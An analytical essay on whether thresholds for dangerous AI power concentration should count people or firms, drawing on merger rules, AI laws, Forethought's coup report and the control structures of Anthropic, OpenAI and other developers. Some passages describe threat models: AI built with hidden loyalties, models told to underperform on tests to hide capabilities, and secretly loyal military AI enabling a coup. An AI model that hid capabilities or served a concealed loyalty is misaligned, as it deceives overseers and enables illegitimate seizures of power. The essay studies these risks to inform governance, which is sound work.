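# Should AI danger thresholds count people or firms? Objections and replies

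## What does it mean to count people rather than firms?

Concentration in an industry usually means concentration among companies. Competition authorities look at market shares, and people who follow AI policy compare developers by revenue or by the computing power they own. These are firm-level measures because their unit is the company, however it is organized internally.

Some researchers who study how AI might help someone seize power worry about how few people, rather than how few firms, could direct the most capable systems. Two companies of the same size can differ greatly in this number. A person-count threshold would signal danger when fewer than a stated number of people can direct a stated amount of AI capability. No known law or published standard uses such a threshold, so anyone assessing the idea has to piece it together from related work.

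### The company as the unit

Economists' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Each *s* is one firm's share in percentage points. A monopolist has a share of 100, so the maximum HHI is 10,000. In a hypothetical market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 3,000. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined share of 30 contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400.

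Under their 2010 guidelines, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department presumed a merger between competitors illegal if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines lowered those levels to 1,800 and 100, and the agencies now call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms is therefore highly concentrated (an HHI of 2,000), while one split equally among six is not (about 1,667). The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the courts make the final decision.

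The 2023 guidelines are still in effect. In *Merger Guidelines* (2025), a memo to FTC staff, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed them as the framework for merger review until the agencies adopt a revision. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *Here to Stay?* (2025) that the leadership of the Justice Department's antitrust division had done the same. Ferguson applied the guidelines in September 2026, in his *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) on a hospital sale, although that statement dealt with the rules for failing firms, not the HHI.

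Suppose the founder of the largest of the four invented firms holds most of the votes, and a nine-member board that decides by majority later takes over the founder's powers. The HHI stays at 3,000, but the number of people who must agree before the firm acts rises from one to five.

Laws written for AI use other quantities, but they also apply to models or firms. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it places extra duties on the model's provider. The European Commission may also consider the number of registered users when it decides whether to designate a model, but using a model is very different from deciding what its developer does with it.

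California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act places its duties on large developers of frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in existence. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue trigger of over $500 million. If two developers had the same computing power and revenue, none of these triggers would distinguish one run by a single person from one where every major decision needs a dozen signatures. Computing power and revenue are practical triggers because they leave records such as bills and accounts, while the ability to give an order and have it obeyed mostly doesn't.

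### Four things to specify

A person-count threshold must specify what people control, how much of it, how many people must share that control, and what happens when the count falls below that number.

"Directing" an AI system can mean several powers, and different people may hold them. One person may be able to instruct the running copies of a model. Another may be able to remove the limits on what those copies will do, or to copy the weights, the learned numbers the model needs to run. Someone else may decide how to train its successor. It matters which of these powers a threshold counts, because different routes to a seizure of power depend on different ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a chief executive who has an AI workforce build secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. That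 generation then designs later ones with the same loyalty, and some of these end up in the military. On this route the dangerous power is control over training, so a regulator who counted only the people able to give orders to the current public model would count the wrong group.

The threshold needs a minimum amount of AI as well as a count of people, because one person directing one AI system is an everyday event. Without that minimum, a student adapting a small model at home would meet the threshold. Forethought sets its own bar by capability, focusing on systems that surpass top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It stated in April 2025 that all its risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than what then existed. Computing power would be easier to verify than capability, but it is only a proxy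 for it. A cautious designer might add further conditions, such as that no outside body can check what the few people do. A threshold that requires several such conditions at once is called a combined trigger. It is meant to reduce false alarms, in which the count is low but there is no unusual problem.

Researchers disagree about what the headcount threshold should be. Whatever number is chosen would have to stay fixed for some time. Ferguson defended keeping the merger guidelines partly by arguing that businesses and courts cannot rely on guidelines that change with every administration, and the same reasoning applies to a headcount.

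The consequence of crossing the threshold could range from a public warning or a request for information to an audit, a duty to add another approver, or a ban on the arrangement. How accurate the count must be depends on which of these a legislator picks. A rough estimate is enough to justify a phone call from a regulator, but it would be a poor basis for ordering a company to change who runs it. For such orders, the merger guidelines offer a middle course, in which crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the company may try to overturn.

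### Who can decide, and who can get it done

Formal control is decision-making power that comes from shares, charters, contracts or laws. Effective control is the power to get a decision carried out, even when staff, investors or officials resist. Either can exist without the other.

A ruler can have nearly unlimited formal control and still depend on other people. Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, and any of these groups can stall or refuse. Dean, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, similarly argues in the essay *These Parchment Barriers*, written in a personal capacity, that power has always depended on the cooperation of many people and may soon stop doing so.

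Effective control can also go far beyond what the rules allow. Forethought imagines a president who demands that AI systems across the executive branch put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a future in which candidates still compete for votes while a handful of people are "de facto controlling" the political decisions that matter.

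80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional story about a US company called Apex AI. The government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council and gives Apex three of the seats. If the council decides by majority (the story leaves the voting rule open), Apex is two votes short of formal control. But Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. A few years later, systems belonging to Apex and one other company draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, and the two companies' executives could take over the council if they wanted to. A count based on the council's charter would give five people, the number needed for a majority, but it would overlook the power those executives have through their software. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows why a person-count threshold that relied on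 charters alone could miss the kind of case it is meant to catch.

The quantity to count, then, is the smallest sufficient group: the fewest people who, acting together, can direct a system without anyone else's consent or help. For a given task *T*, such as retraining a model or sending its weights elsewhere, it is

$$k(T) = \min\{\,|S| : \text{the people in } S \text{ can do } T \text{ with no consent or help from anyone else}\,\}$$

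where |*S*| is the number of people in the group *S*. A person-count threshold set at *n* signals danger when *k*(*T*) is less than *n*. One can work out *k* on paper, from votes and legal powers, or in practice, from who could really carry the task through, and the two results may be far apart. A founder with a majority of the votes has a formal count of one. If the task needs thirty engineers who might refuse, and no one can replace them, the effective count is above thirty.

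The phrase "consent or help" covers people who must approve a project and people who must work on it. Suppose a chief executive needs three engineers to run a training job and a security officer to approve it. The smallest sufficient group has five members. If AI systems that follow the chief executive's instructions take over the engineers' work, the group shrinks to two without any rule change or vote. If the security officer's approval is also no longer required, it shrinks to one. Automation inside a developer could therefore lower the count while every firm-level measure stayed the same.

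The smallest sufficient group can be much smaller than the number of people who have access. Suppose a hundred engineers can each copy a model's weights without asking anybody. The smallest sufficient group for copying the weights is one. If the company requires a colleague's approval for each copy, the group grows to two, but the same hundred people still have access. So a rule that required more people to have access wouldn't stop one engineer from copying the weights alone, and might make that problem worse.

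### The nearest published formulations

The closest thing to a person-count rule is in Forethought's report on coups that advanced AI would make possible, with "a small group—or even just one person" behind them. Forethought recommends that governments adopt a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This answers all four questions, though loosely. The rule applies to military AI systems, sets the amount at enough for a coup, requires more than one person to direct that many, and takes the form of a prohibition. The weak part is "enough", because nobody could look up the amount in advance. It may be a small fraction of an army, since Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

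The recommendation also doesn't extend to AI companies, since Forethought's summary list for developers has no matching headcount. The list includes audits, security that holds up even against senior executives, and sharing capabilities with several independent parties. Sharing doesn't change the size of the smallest sufficient group for any one system, but it gives other people comparable systems with which to resist. Someone persuaded by Forethought's report would therefore want more than a person-count threshold. The number of firms still matters in Forethought's account. According to the report, the risk is significantly higher when a single project leads the field, but a serious risk remains with several equally capable companies because executives or senior officials could still exploit their positions.

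Other writers are vaguer about which unit to count. 80,000 Hours describes how power is spread today by country and company (no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company as much as one percent), but it describes the future danger in terms of people, warning that "a tiny number of people, with no effective oversight" might control the leading systems. That is close to a combined trigger, because it pairs a small number of people with a lack of oversight. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* bases its definition on "a single actor or small group of actors" who gain enough power to severely disempower most people in an entrenched way. An actor could be a person, a company or a state, so the definition leaves open which to count.

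*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter that its author shared on the forum LessWrong as nonplus, uses a specific number. It estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend (nonplus, 2026). The 25 defines the event being forecast and is not a proposed rule. It would be useless as a warning threshold, because once fewer than 25 people controlled the future, nobody would be left in a position to act on the warning. The forecast is still relevant to designing a threshold, because one of the largest routes it identifies is a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. The smallest group able to take control may therefore span two organisations, and a count limited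 to the company's own staff would leave out the head of government.

Most objections to a person-count threshold come from related debates about corporate power and AI regulation, and the people who first made them were usually not discussing headcounts. The versions below apply those objections to the threshold.

- Nobody can measure the number reliably, because effective control shows itself mainly when someone resists.
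- Having one person in charge is how companies ordinarily work, so the alarm would sound almost everywhere.
- To find out who can overrule whom, officials would have to pry into private contracts, messages and decisions.
- Rivals, customers and investors already punish leaders who misuse their position.
- Governments can already stop any executive who becomes too powerful.
- Fewer people is not always worse, since a small group may guard a dangerous system better than a large one and be easier to hold responsible for it.

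## What do measures of firms miss?

The objections to a person-count threshold need answers only if counting people would reveal a danger that counting firms would miss. The best argument that it would comes from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. A reader can accept the early steps of that argument without accepting a later one.

### Rulers and their helpers

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on helpers. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, gave an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers in Ghana took over the government, but the country couldn't function without everyone else's cooperation, and discontent became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. Helpers can also restrain a leader without openly rebelling. Davidson said that a leader dismantling the checks on their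 own office has to give supporters a plausible justification for each move, and that some moves are too brazen to justify.

Forethought then argues that AI systems could do the helpers' work. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. Soldiers are the extreme case. In Davidson's account, US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president planning a coup would get little help from them. Robots that replaced those soldiers might legally be programmed to follow the president's instructions.

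A sceptic can fairly object that if a company replaces an employee who might refuse an instruction with an AI system that might also refuse, the check is still there. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. But it argues that leaders have the motive and authority to push for obedience. In one of its invented scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The finished system refuses illegal instructions but carries out unethical ones, including an instruction to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

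A real company could easily make that decision or the opposite one. The smallest sufficient group shrinks only if the AI replacements obey. If they reliably refused improper orders, they would provide some of the restraint that reluctant employees provide now, and a regulator who looked only at headcount would overestimate the danger the company posed.

### Who gets to use the best systems

Forethought expects fewer developers to have access to the most capable AI, and fewer people within each developer. The causes of the narrowing among developers are familiar from other industries. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the largest training runs, which were on course to cost over a billion dollars each by the start of 2027, according to an estimate the report cites. The first developer to automate its research may pull away from the others. A government might also merge several projects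 into one for security reasons. Firm-level measures would capture most of this, at least eventually.

It is harder for outsiders to see access narrowing inside a developer. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, employees could use "helpful-only" models, versions with few safety guardrails, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects developers to hold back superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons research for much longer, and perhaps to keep them from most of their own staff. Safety is one motive for holding systems back, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies also have strong competitive reasons to use their most capable systems internally, for work too valuable or too risky to offer to customers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the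 EU's AI Act covers a system that a company uses only internally.

The chief executive may be exempt from restrictions on ordinary employees. They could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. A head of state could demand the same in the name of national security. Forethought thinks employees would find it hard to prevent this even if they wanted to.

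Senior figures also strongly influence how a developer allocates its computing power, and they could assign more of it to their own projects. Someone who can run a thousand times as many copies of a model is more powerful than someone else with access to the same model. Forethought therefore recommends that no small group of executives should have much stronger AI for research than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. A headcount of everyone with a login would miss an advantage in computing power.

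Researchers currently have access to powerful models because they need them for their work. If AI systems take over the research, a developer can withdraw that access without slowing the research down. According to Anthropic, AI agents led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, although *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior staff still make the consequential decisions.

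At the end of this process, a few executives or officials could direct a vast AI workforce with capabilities that nobody else has. They might also hide those capabilities, for instance by instructing a model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders would think the firms were evenly matched when one had moved far ahead. All of this is Forethought's prediction, but a company could take each step for ordinary business reasons, without anyone planning a coup.

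### Five firms, then four

Take an invented industry of five AI developers with equal market shares. Suppose that training and running a new frontier model at any of them takes the cooperation of at least 2,000 people. The firms then automate nearly all of this work with obedient AI systems, until three people at each firm can do it without anyone else's consent or help. Sales don't change, so every firm still has 20 percent of the market:

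$$\text{HHI} = 5 \times 20^2 = 2{,}000$$

This was also the HHI before the automation. Now two of the firms merge, and three people run the combined company:

$$\text{HHI} = 40^2 + 3 \times 20^2 = 2{,}800$$

The index has risen by 800 points, while the smallest sufficient group in each firm is still three.

| Situation | HHI | Smallest sufficient group in each firm | Fewest people who could direct over half of the industry's AI |
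|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms before automation | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Five firms after automation | 2,000 | 3 | 9 |
| Four firms after the merger | 2,800 | 3 | 6 |

The last column assumes that each firm's share of AI capability equals its market share and that nobody belongs to the group at two firms. Before the merger, it takes three firms to exceed half of AI capability. Afterwards, it takes two, the merged company and one other.

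US agencies would presume this merger illegal under the 2023 guidelines. But the HHI would not have drawn their attention to the automation, which left 9,985 people unable to hold anything up by refusing.

The HHI still serves its purpose here. Competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would leave buyers with too few sellers, and buyers had five sellers both before and after the automation. Customers also have some influence over what a developer does with its AI, but they don't approve its training runs. A person count is meant instead to measure how many people could still stop a leader by saying no.

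The squaring in the HHI also makes it better suited to measuring market power than the risk of a coup. It gives large firms most of the weight, so a firm with 10 percent of the market barely affects the index, but a small share of the available force can be enough for a coup. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of a country's military AI systems, provided that the other 90 percent did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. He was talking about shares of an army, not of a market, but his example is a reason to doubt that a developer with a small market share must be harmless.

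A defender of firm-level measures could reasonably object that the five-firm example unfairly holds market shares fixed while the firms transform themselves. The first firm to automate its research might well build better products and take customers from the others, which would raise the HHI. But if all five automated at a similar pace, their shares wouldn't need to change. Even a firm far ahead of the others affects market shares only once it sells what it has built, which may be months after its own executives have started using it.

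### Tracing companies to their owners

Analysts can partly repair firm-level measures by tracing who controls each company, and US merger law already has a method for this. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government, and the notification rules define a party to the deal as an "ultimate parent entity", which no other entity controls, together with everything it controls. An older text of the rules on the FTC's website, which records its last amendment in 1987, counts a human being as an entity. In one of its examples, a person controls two otherwise separate corporations, and the rules treat all three as a single party.

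Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide to merger law, confirms that an individual can still be the ultimate parent. The current regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules, include instructions for filings by a natural person.

For a corporation, control means holding at least 50 percent of the voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. The rules follow control through several layers of companies. In one example, a partner is entitled to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each of those is entitled to a third of the profits of another partnership. The partner counts as controlling that last partnership, even though the partner receives only a third of its profits. The rules also count each spouse's shares as also belonging to the other, so a couple can't avoid the 50 percent threshold by splitting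 a stake.

Suppose one investor buys half the voting shares in two of the five firms from the example, before any merger. An analyst who counts each company separately gets an HHI of 2,000. One who groups companies by ultimate parent treats the two firms as one with 40 percent of the market and gets 2,800, the same as after the merger. If the investor bought half of all five, the grouped HHI would be 10,000. The filing rules use this grouping only to decide who must report a deal, but it also works for calculating an HHI. Grouping by parent therefore deals well with a single owner hidden behind several companies, which a simple count of firms would miss.

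It does less well with people who have power over a company without owning half of it. If no one passes the control test, the company is its own ultimate parent, whether a committee or one dominant executive runs it. A shareholder with 30 percent doesn't count as controlling the company, even if the other shares are so scattered that 30 percent is enough to win every vote. When a trust owns shares, the rules generally treat the trust as the holder, so a trustee who looks after several trusts doesn't usually have to add their holdings together. If a foreign state directly controls two corporations, they count as separate parties because the rules don't classify a state as an entity, so a head of state who could give orders to both would go unnoticed.

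The rules can also name too many people. If two shareholders each own 50 percent of a company, both are ultimate parents. But where decisions need a majority, neither can direct the company alone, and on paper the smallest group that can is the two of them together. Listing both makes sense for a merger filing, which is meant to show the regulator every important connection, but it isn't a count of who can direct the company.

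For a short time, the US merger form required under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act covered more information about people. A version in force from February 2025 required filers to report overlapping officers and directors and overlapping minority shareholdings, according to the law firm BCLP's *HSR in Flux*. A federal court in Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026. On 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the FTC appealed, according to Reed Smith's *Update to our February 2026 alert* (2026). The older form came back into use, and filers no longer have to provide a list of certain officers and directors, according to Paul, Weiss' *HSR Notification Requirements Revert to Old Rules* (2026).

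The longer form could have revealed that one person sat on the boards of two AI developers, but not whether that person could retrain either company's model without help. Ownership records and lists of directors concern formal control over companies, while the narrowing that Forethought describes happens inside a company, as people get or lose access to its systems. An investor could own every share in a developer and still depend on 2,000 employees. Three of those employees might eventually be able to run everything without the others, even if they owned no shares.

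### Market power as political power

The number of firms still matters. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives an economic argument for this, based on a future in which AI can do any cognitive task that humans can. The market for AI models would then be the entire economy, and if a few developers dominated it, whoever controlled the systems would probably gain unprecedented power over politics and society as well as prices. Competition policy would therefore also limit that power. The argument is about companies and doesn't depend on how many people run each one, but it is a reason not to replace the HHI with a headcount.

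Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among AI developers, not a monopoly. When they wrote the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technological lead with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra still saw forces that could reverse this trend, including the rising cost of building each generation of frontier models, which leaves room for fewer developers in a market of a given size. But the market was also growing, and they found it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. They also thought that network effects, which helped a few online platforms become dominant, were much weaker for AI, since one person using ChatGPT gains little when others join.

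The force that matters most for a person-count threshold is what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models than its rivals will make faster progress on its next model. As long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the developer's lead keeps growing, and in the extreme case it ends up with a large monopoly.

This is the same automation of research that worries Forethought. As AI takes over the work, the leading developer may pull away from its competitors and also need fewer people. The two kinds of concentration could therefore happen together, and an analyst would need the HHI to see the rivals falling behind and a headcount to see the staff becoming unnecessary.

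The remedies overlap as well. To counter the feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest compulsory sharing of research results and quick access for outsiders to the leading companies' best tools. They warn that openness may become unsafe as models get more dangerous, and that safety might then have to take priority over competition. Forethought makes a narrower proposal that developers share dangerous capabilities with trusted outsiders, such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. Under either proposal, the same three people could still run the firm in the example, but others would be better able to keep them in check.

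Rival firms already provide some of that check, so the merger in the example matters too. Automation causes most of the harm by cutting the number of people who could direct over half of the industry's AI from 6,000 to nine. The merger then cuts it to six and removes one of the few organisations that might have been strong enough to resist the others. Every remaining firm matters much more with three people in each group than with 2,000, when losing a competitor still left 4,000 people whose cooperation was necessary.

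If a government merged all the developers into a single national project, the HHI would be 10,000 whatever the project's internal rules were. Forethought would rather avoid such a project unless other risks make it necessary. If one does go ahead, Forethought wants checks and balances among the senior officials so that no individual can decide too much alone. The HHI wouldn't reflect those checks, so anyone looking for them would have to examine how many people it took to give the project an order.

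## How many people control a frontier AI developer today?

A threshold based on how many people direct an AI developer is useless if nobody can measure that number, however good the argument for the threshold. The simplest way to test whether it can be measured is to try counting those people at one company.

Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before selling the shares, the company had to tell investors who would be able to outvote them.

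### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, describes five classes of stock. Ordinary investors get Class A, with one vote per share. A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and issuing more stock doesn't reduce that percentage. Founder LLC owns the Class F share. Its members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

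The Class F share gives the founders no claim on profits, and their votes don't depend on how much other stock they keep. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic warned public investors that they generally won't affect the outcome of a vote or a director's election, "regardless of how they vote".

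Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that four people are therefore enough to decide. People often call Benjamin Mann a co-founder, but he isn't a member of Founder LLC, so anyone who counted founders from press profiles might start with eight people and wrongly arrive at a majority of five.

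There are two exceptions. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. And if no majority agrees, which is the only time public investors get a say, the share's votes generally follow the split among the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and the seventh abstains. If 60 percent of the Class A votes are in favour, so are 60 percent of the votes on the founders' share, and the proposal passes.

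Even then, the seven founders together hold a bit over a fifth of the Class A vote. Financial Express reported that each founder's personal holding carries 1.6 percent of all votes, which comes to about 11 percent for the seven, out of the 49.9 percent that belongs to Class A.

Four founders can thus win almost any ordinary shareholder vote. But shareholders don't vote on training runs or on who may use an unrestricted model. The founders' share mostly lets them choose some, but not most, of the people who supervise those decisions.

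### The trust and the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, elects four directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Holders of the founders' share and the Class A shares elect the other three. Four founders have 50.1 percent of the votes for those seats, so they can fill all three.

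The trust has seats for five trustees. When Lichtenberg wrote in October 2026, it had four, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them can choose a majority of the board, whether or not the fifth seat is filled.

The trustees can't manage Anthropic or set its strategy, even though the trust looks like the smallest group with real power over the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so they would have to work through the board. If the directors they had chosen refused to dismiss Amodei, three trustees could replace them with four who were willing, for a total of seven people. If four sitting directors already wanted him gone, they could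 dismiss him without the trustees. The smallest group that can dismiss the chief executive is therefore four directors, and the trust matters because it can change who they are.

Choosing the entire board requires both groups. Popular AI (2026) observed in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and Founder LLC can together elect every director. Under the same assumption about how the trustees vote, this takes three trustees and four founders, again seven people.

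Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" if one person, group or entity holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Such a company may skip some of the usual requirements, such as having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic qualifies because of its trust, according to a Reuters report on KSL, a Utah news site. The trust fills four of the seven seats, or 57 percent of the board. The founders' 50.1 percent applies only to votes for the other three seats, which amounts to about 21 percent of the votes for the whole board.

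The label doesn't show how many people control a company, though it would tempt a regulator because it is public and easy to check. A company with one dominant shareholder gets the same label as one controlled by a trust that a committee runs.

### Who would win a dispute

thezvi, a newsletter that went through the filing closely, argued that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. This is surprising for people who fill only three of seven seats. Part of the explanation is a class of stock for employees, Class E, which has votes on a limited set of matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

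That would take at least four founders, if the usual majority rule applies, plus enough employees to carry the Class E vote. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, but each one's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. A few early employees with very large pledges might outvote thousands of recent recruits. Without a list of pledges, an outsider can't work out how many people the rule requires.

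Reading the company's charter doesn't always settle such questions either. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the version that applied before the listing. Its author read one article as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the trust held its special stock. They thought this reading seemed crazy, saw a tension with another article, and suspected they had misunderstood it. Anthropic has since replaced those terms, but the episode is a reason to be somewhat cautious about formal counts, because a careful reader may be unsure who would win even when the rules are public.

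Anthropic's board supervises the company, while executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude. The formal count for an order that doesn't need board approval is one, the chief executive. The effective count is higher if the order needs staff who might refuse.

### When founders leave

A founder drops out of Founder LLC by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report. Those who remain keep one vote each. With *m* members left, the number needed for a majority is

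$$\left\lfloor \frac{m}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Six members still need four votes. Five or four members need three, and three members need two. Two people could therefore end up directing a share with 50.1 percent of the votes, without anyone changing a rule.

The founders' share can end, though. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. If the ordinary majority rule still applied during the combined 540 days, a single remaining founder could direct the share. The Straits Times mentions successors as well as founders, so replacements may be able to keep the arrangement going.

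Once the share is gone, Class A holders would decide general matters and fill the seats that the trust doesn't. The smallest group able to win a shareholder vote would then depend on who owned large blocks of stock. The trust would still choose most of the board, so three people would still be enough to control the board through it. KSL reported that the board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, which usually make it slower for shareholders to replace directors.

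### SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI

The other large developers have simpler voting arrangements. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. The Straits Times said the listing concentrated power with SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic planned to spread power among its founders. That suggests one person controls SpaceX, although confirming it would require knowing Musk's exact share of the votes.

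One person has enough votes to control Meta. The company told investors in its annual report for 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, could exercise a majority of the votes and so decide who sits on the board. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings while the company resisted.

Two people control Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. According to Alphabet's annual report for 2024, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half the shareholder votes, and neither could win a vote alone. They didn't manage the company day to day, however. Sundar Pichai was Alphabet's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind. If Page and Brin had sold a fairly modest number of their shares, they would have needed a third person's support to win a vote.

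When OpenAI announced its restructuring in October 2025, it kept a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. At the end of 2025, five people were enough for a majority on the foundation's board.

These are all counts of formal control. OpenAI has also provided the best-known test of whether formal control works when people resist it.

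### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that it had lost confidence in him. The board had six members, including Altman himself. Four of them removed him: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner. Their formal authority was unusually strong, since they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained. (Time wrote of three directors who fired Altman, perhaps leaving out Sutskever, who changed sides within days.)

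Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research group. According to news reports at the time, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalties, because the dismissal threatened the value of their equity in a company worth over $80 billion. Five days after the board fired him, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

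Four directors had the formal power to replace OpenAI's chief executive, and they did so for five days, but they couldn't make the change last without staff to run the company. The four directors and the 70 or so employees who hadn't signed the letter threatening to leave evidently weren't enough to keep OpenAI going under someone else, or at least the directors didn't think so. The smallest sufficient group wasn't necessarily larger than 74, though, because a different group of that size, including Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI's best researchers, might have managed. Nor does anyone know how many of the 700 who signed would have left.

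The staff also used their power to protect the chief executive from the people whose job was to oversee him. A high effective count is often good, because it means that many people can refuse an improper order. Here the staff's refusals kept one man in his post, and a regulator looking only at the count couldn't have distinguished them from refusals of an improper order.

At the time, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. But the trust was much less tested than his assurance implied. Fortune (2026), writing about a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission authority over the investors in a for-profit business. One failed spectacularly and another had already been through one crisis, so there is very little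 evidence about how often such guardians get their way. Anthropic's employees also own stock in the company, which is worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so they have the same financial reasons to resist a decision that threatens its value.

The employees' threat worked in 2023 because OpenAI couldn't run without them. If AI systems could have done most of their work, 700 resignations would have been much less frightening, and the four directors might well have won. Automation should therefore bring the effective count closer to the formal one, at least when the AI systems obey whoever has legal authority. That would make the number easier to measure, but also more worrying. The systems might instead obey whoever has the passwords, who need not be a director or shareholder.

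### What a range is worth

The counts so far come from different rules, and some rest on assumptions about how a group votes.

| Company | Rule of counting | Number of people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Give a day-to-day order that staff obey | 1 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Choose four of seven directors, if a simple majority of trustees decides | 3 | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Direct the founders' share | 4 | Protos |
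| Anthropic | Decide as a majority of the board | 4 | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic | Choose every director | 7 | Popular AI |
| Anthropic | Overrule the trust | At least 4 founders, plus an unknown number of employees | thezvi |
| Anthropic | Direct the founders' share when three members remain | 2 | The Straits Times |
| SpaceX with xAI | Hold the power that the listing concentrated | 1 | The Straits Times |
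| Meta | Win a shareholder vote | 1 | Annual report for 2024 |
| Alphabet | Win a shareholder vote | 2 | Annual report for 2024 |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | 4 (Time implies 3) | News reports and Time |
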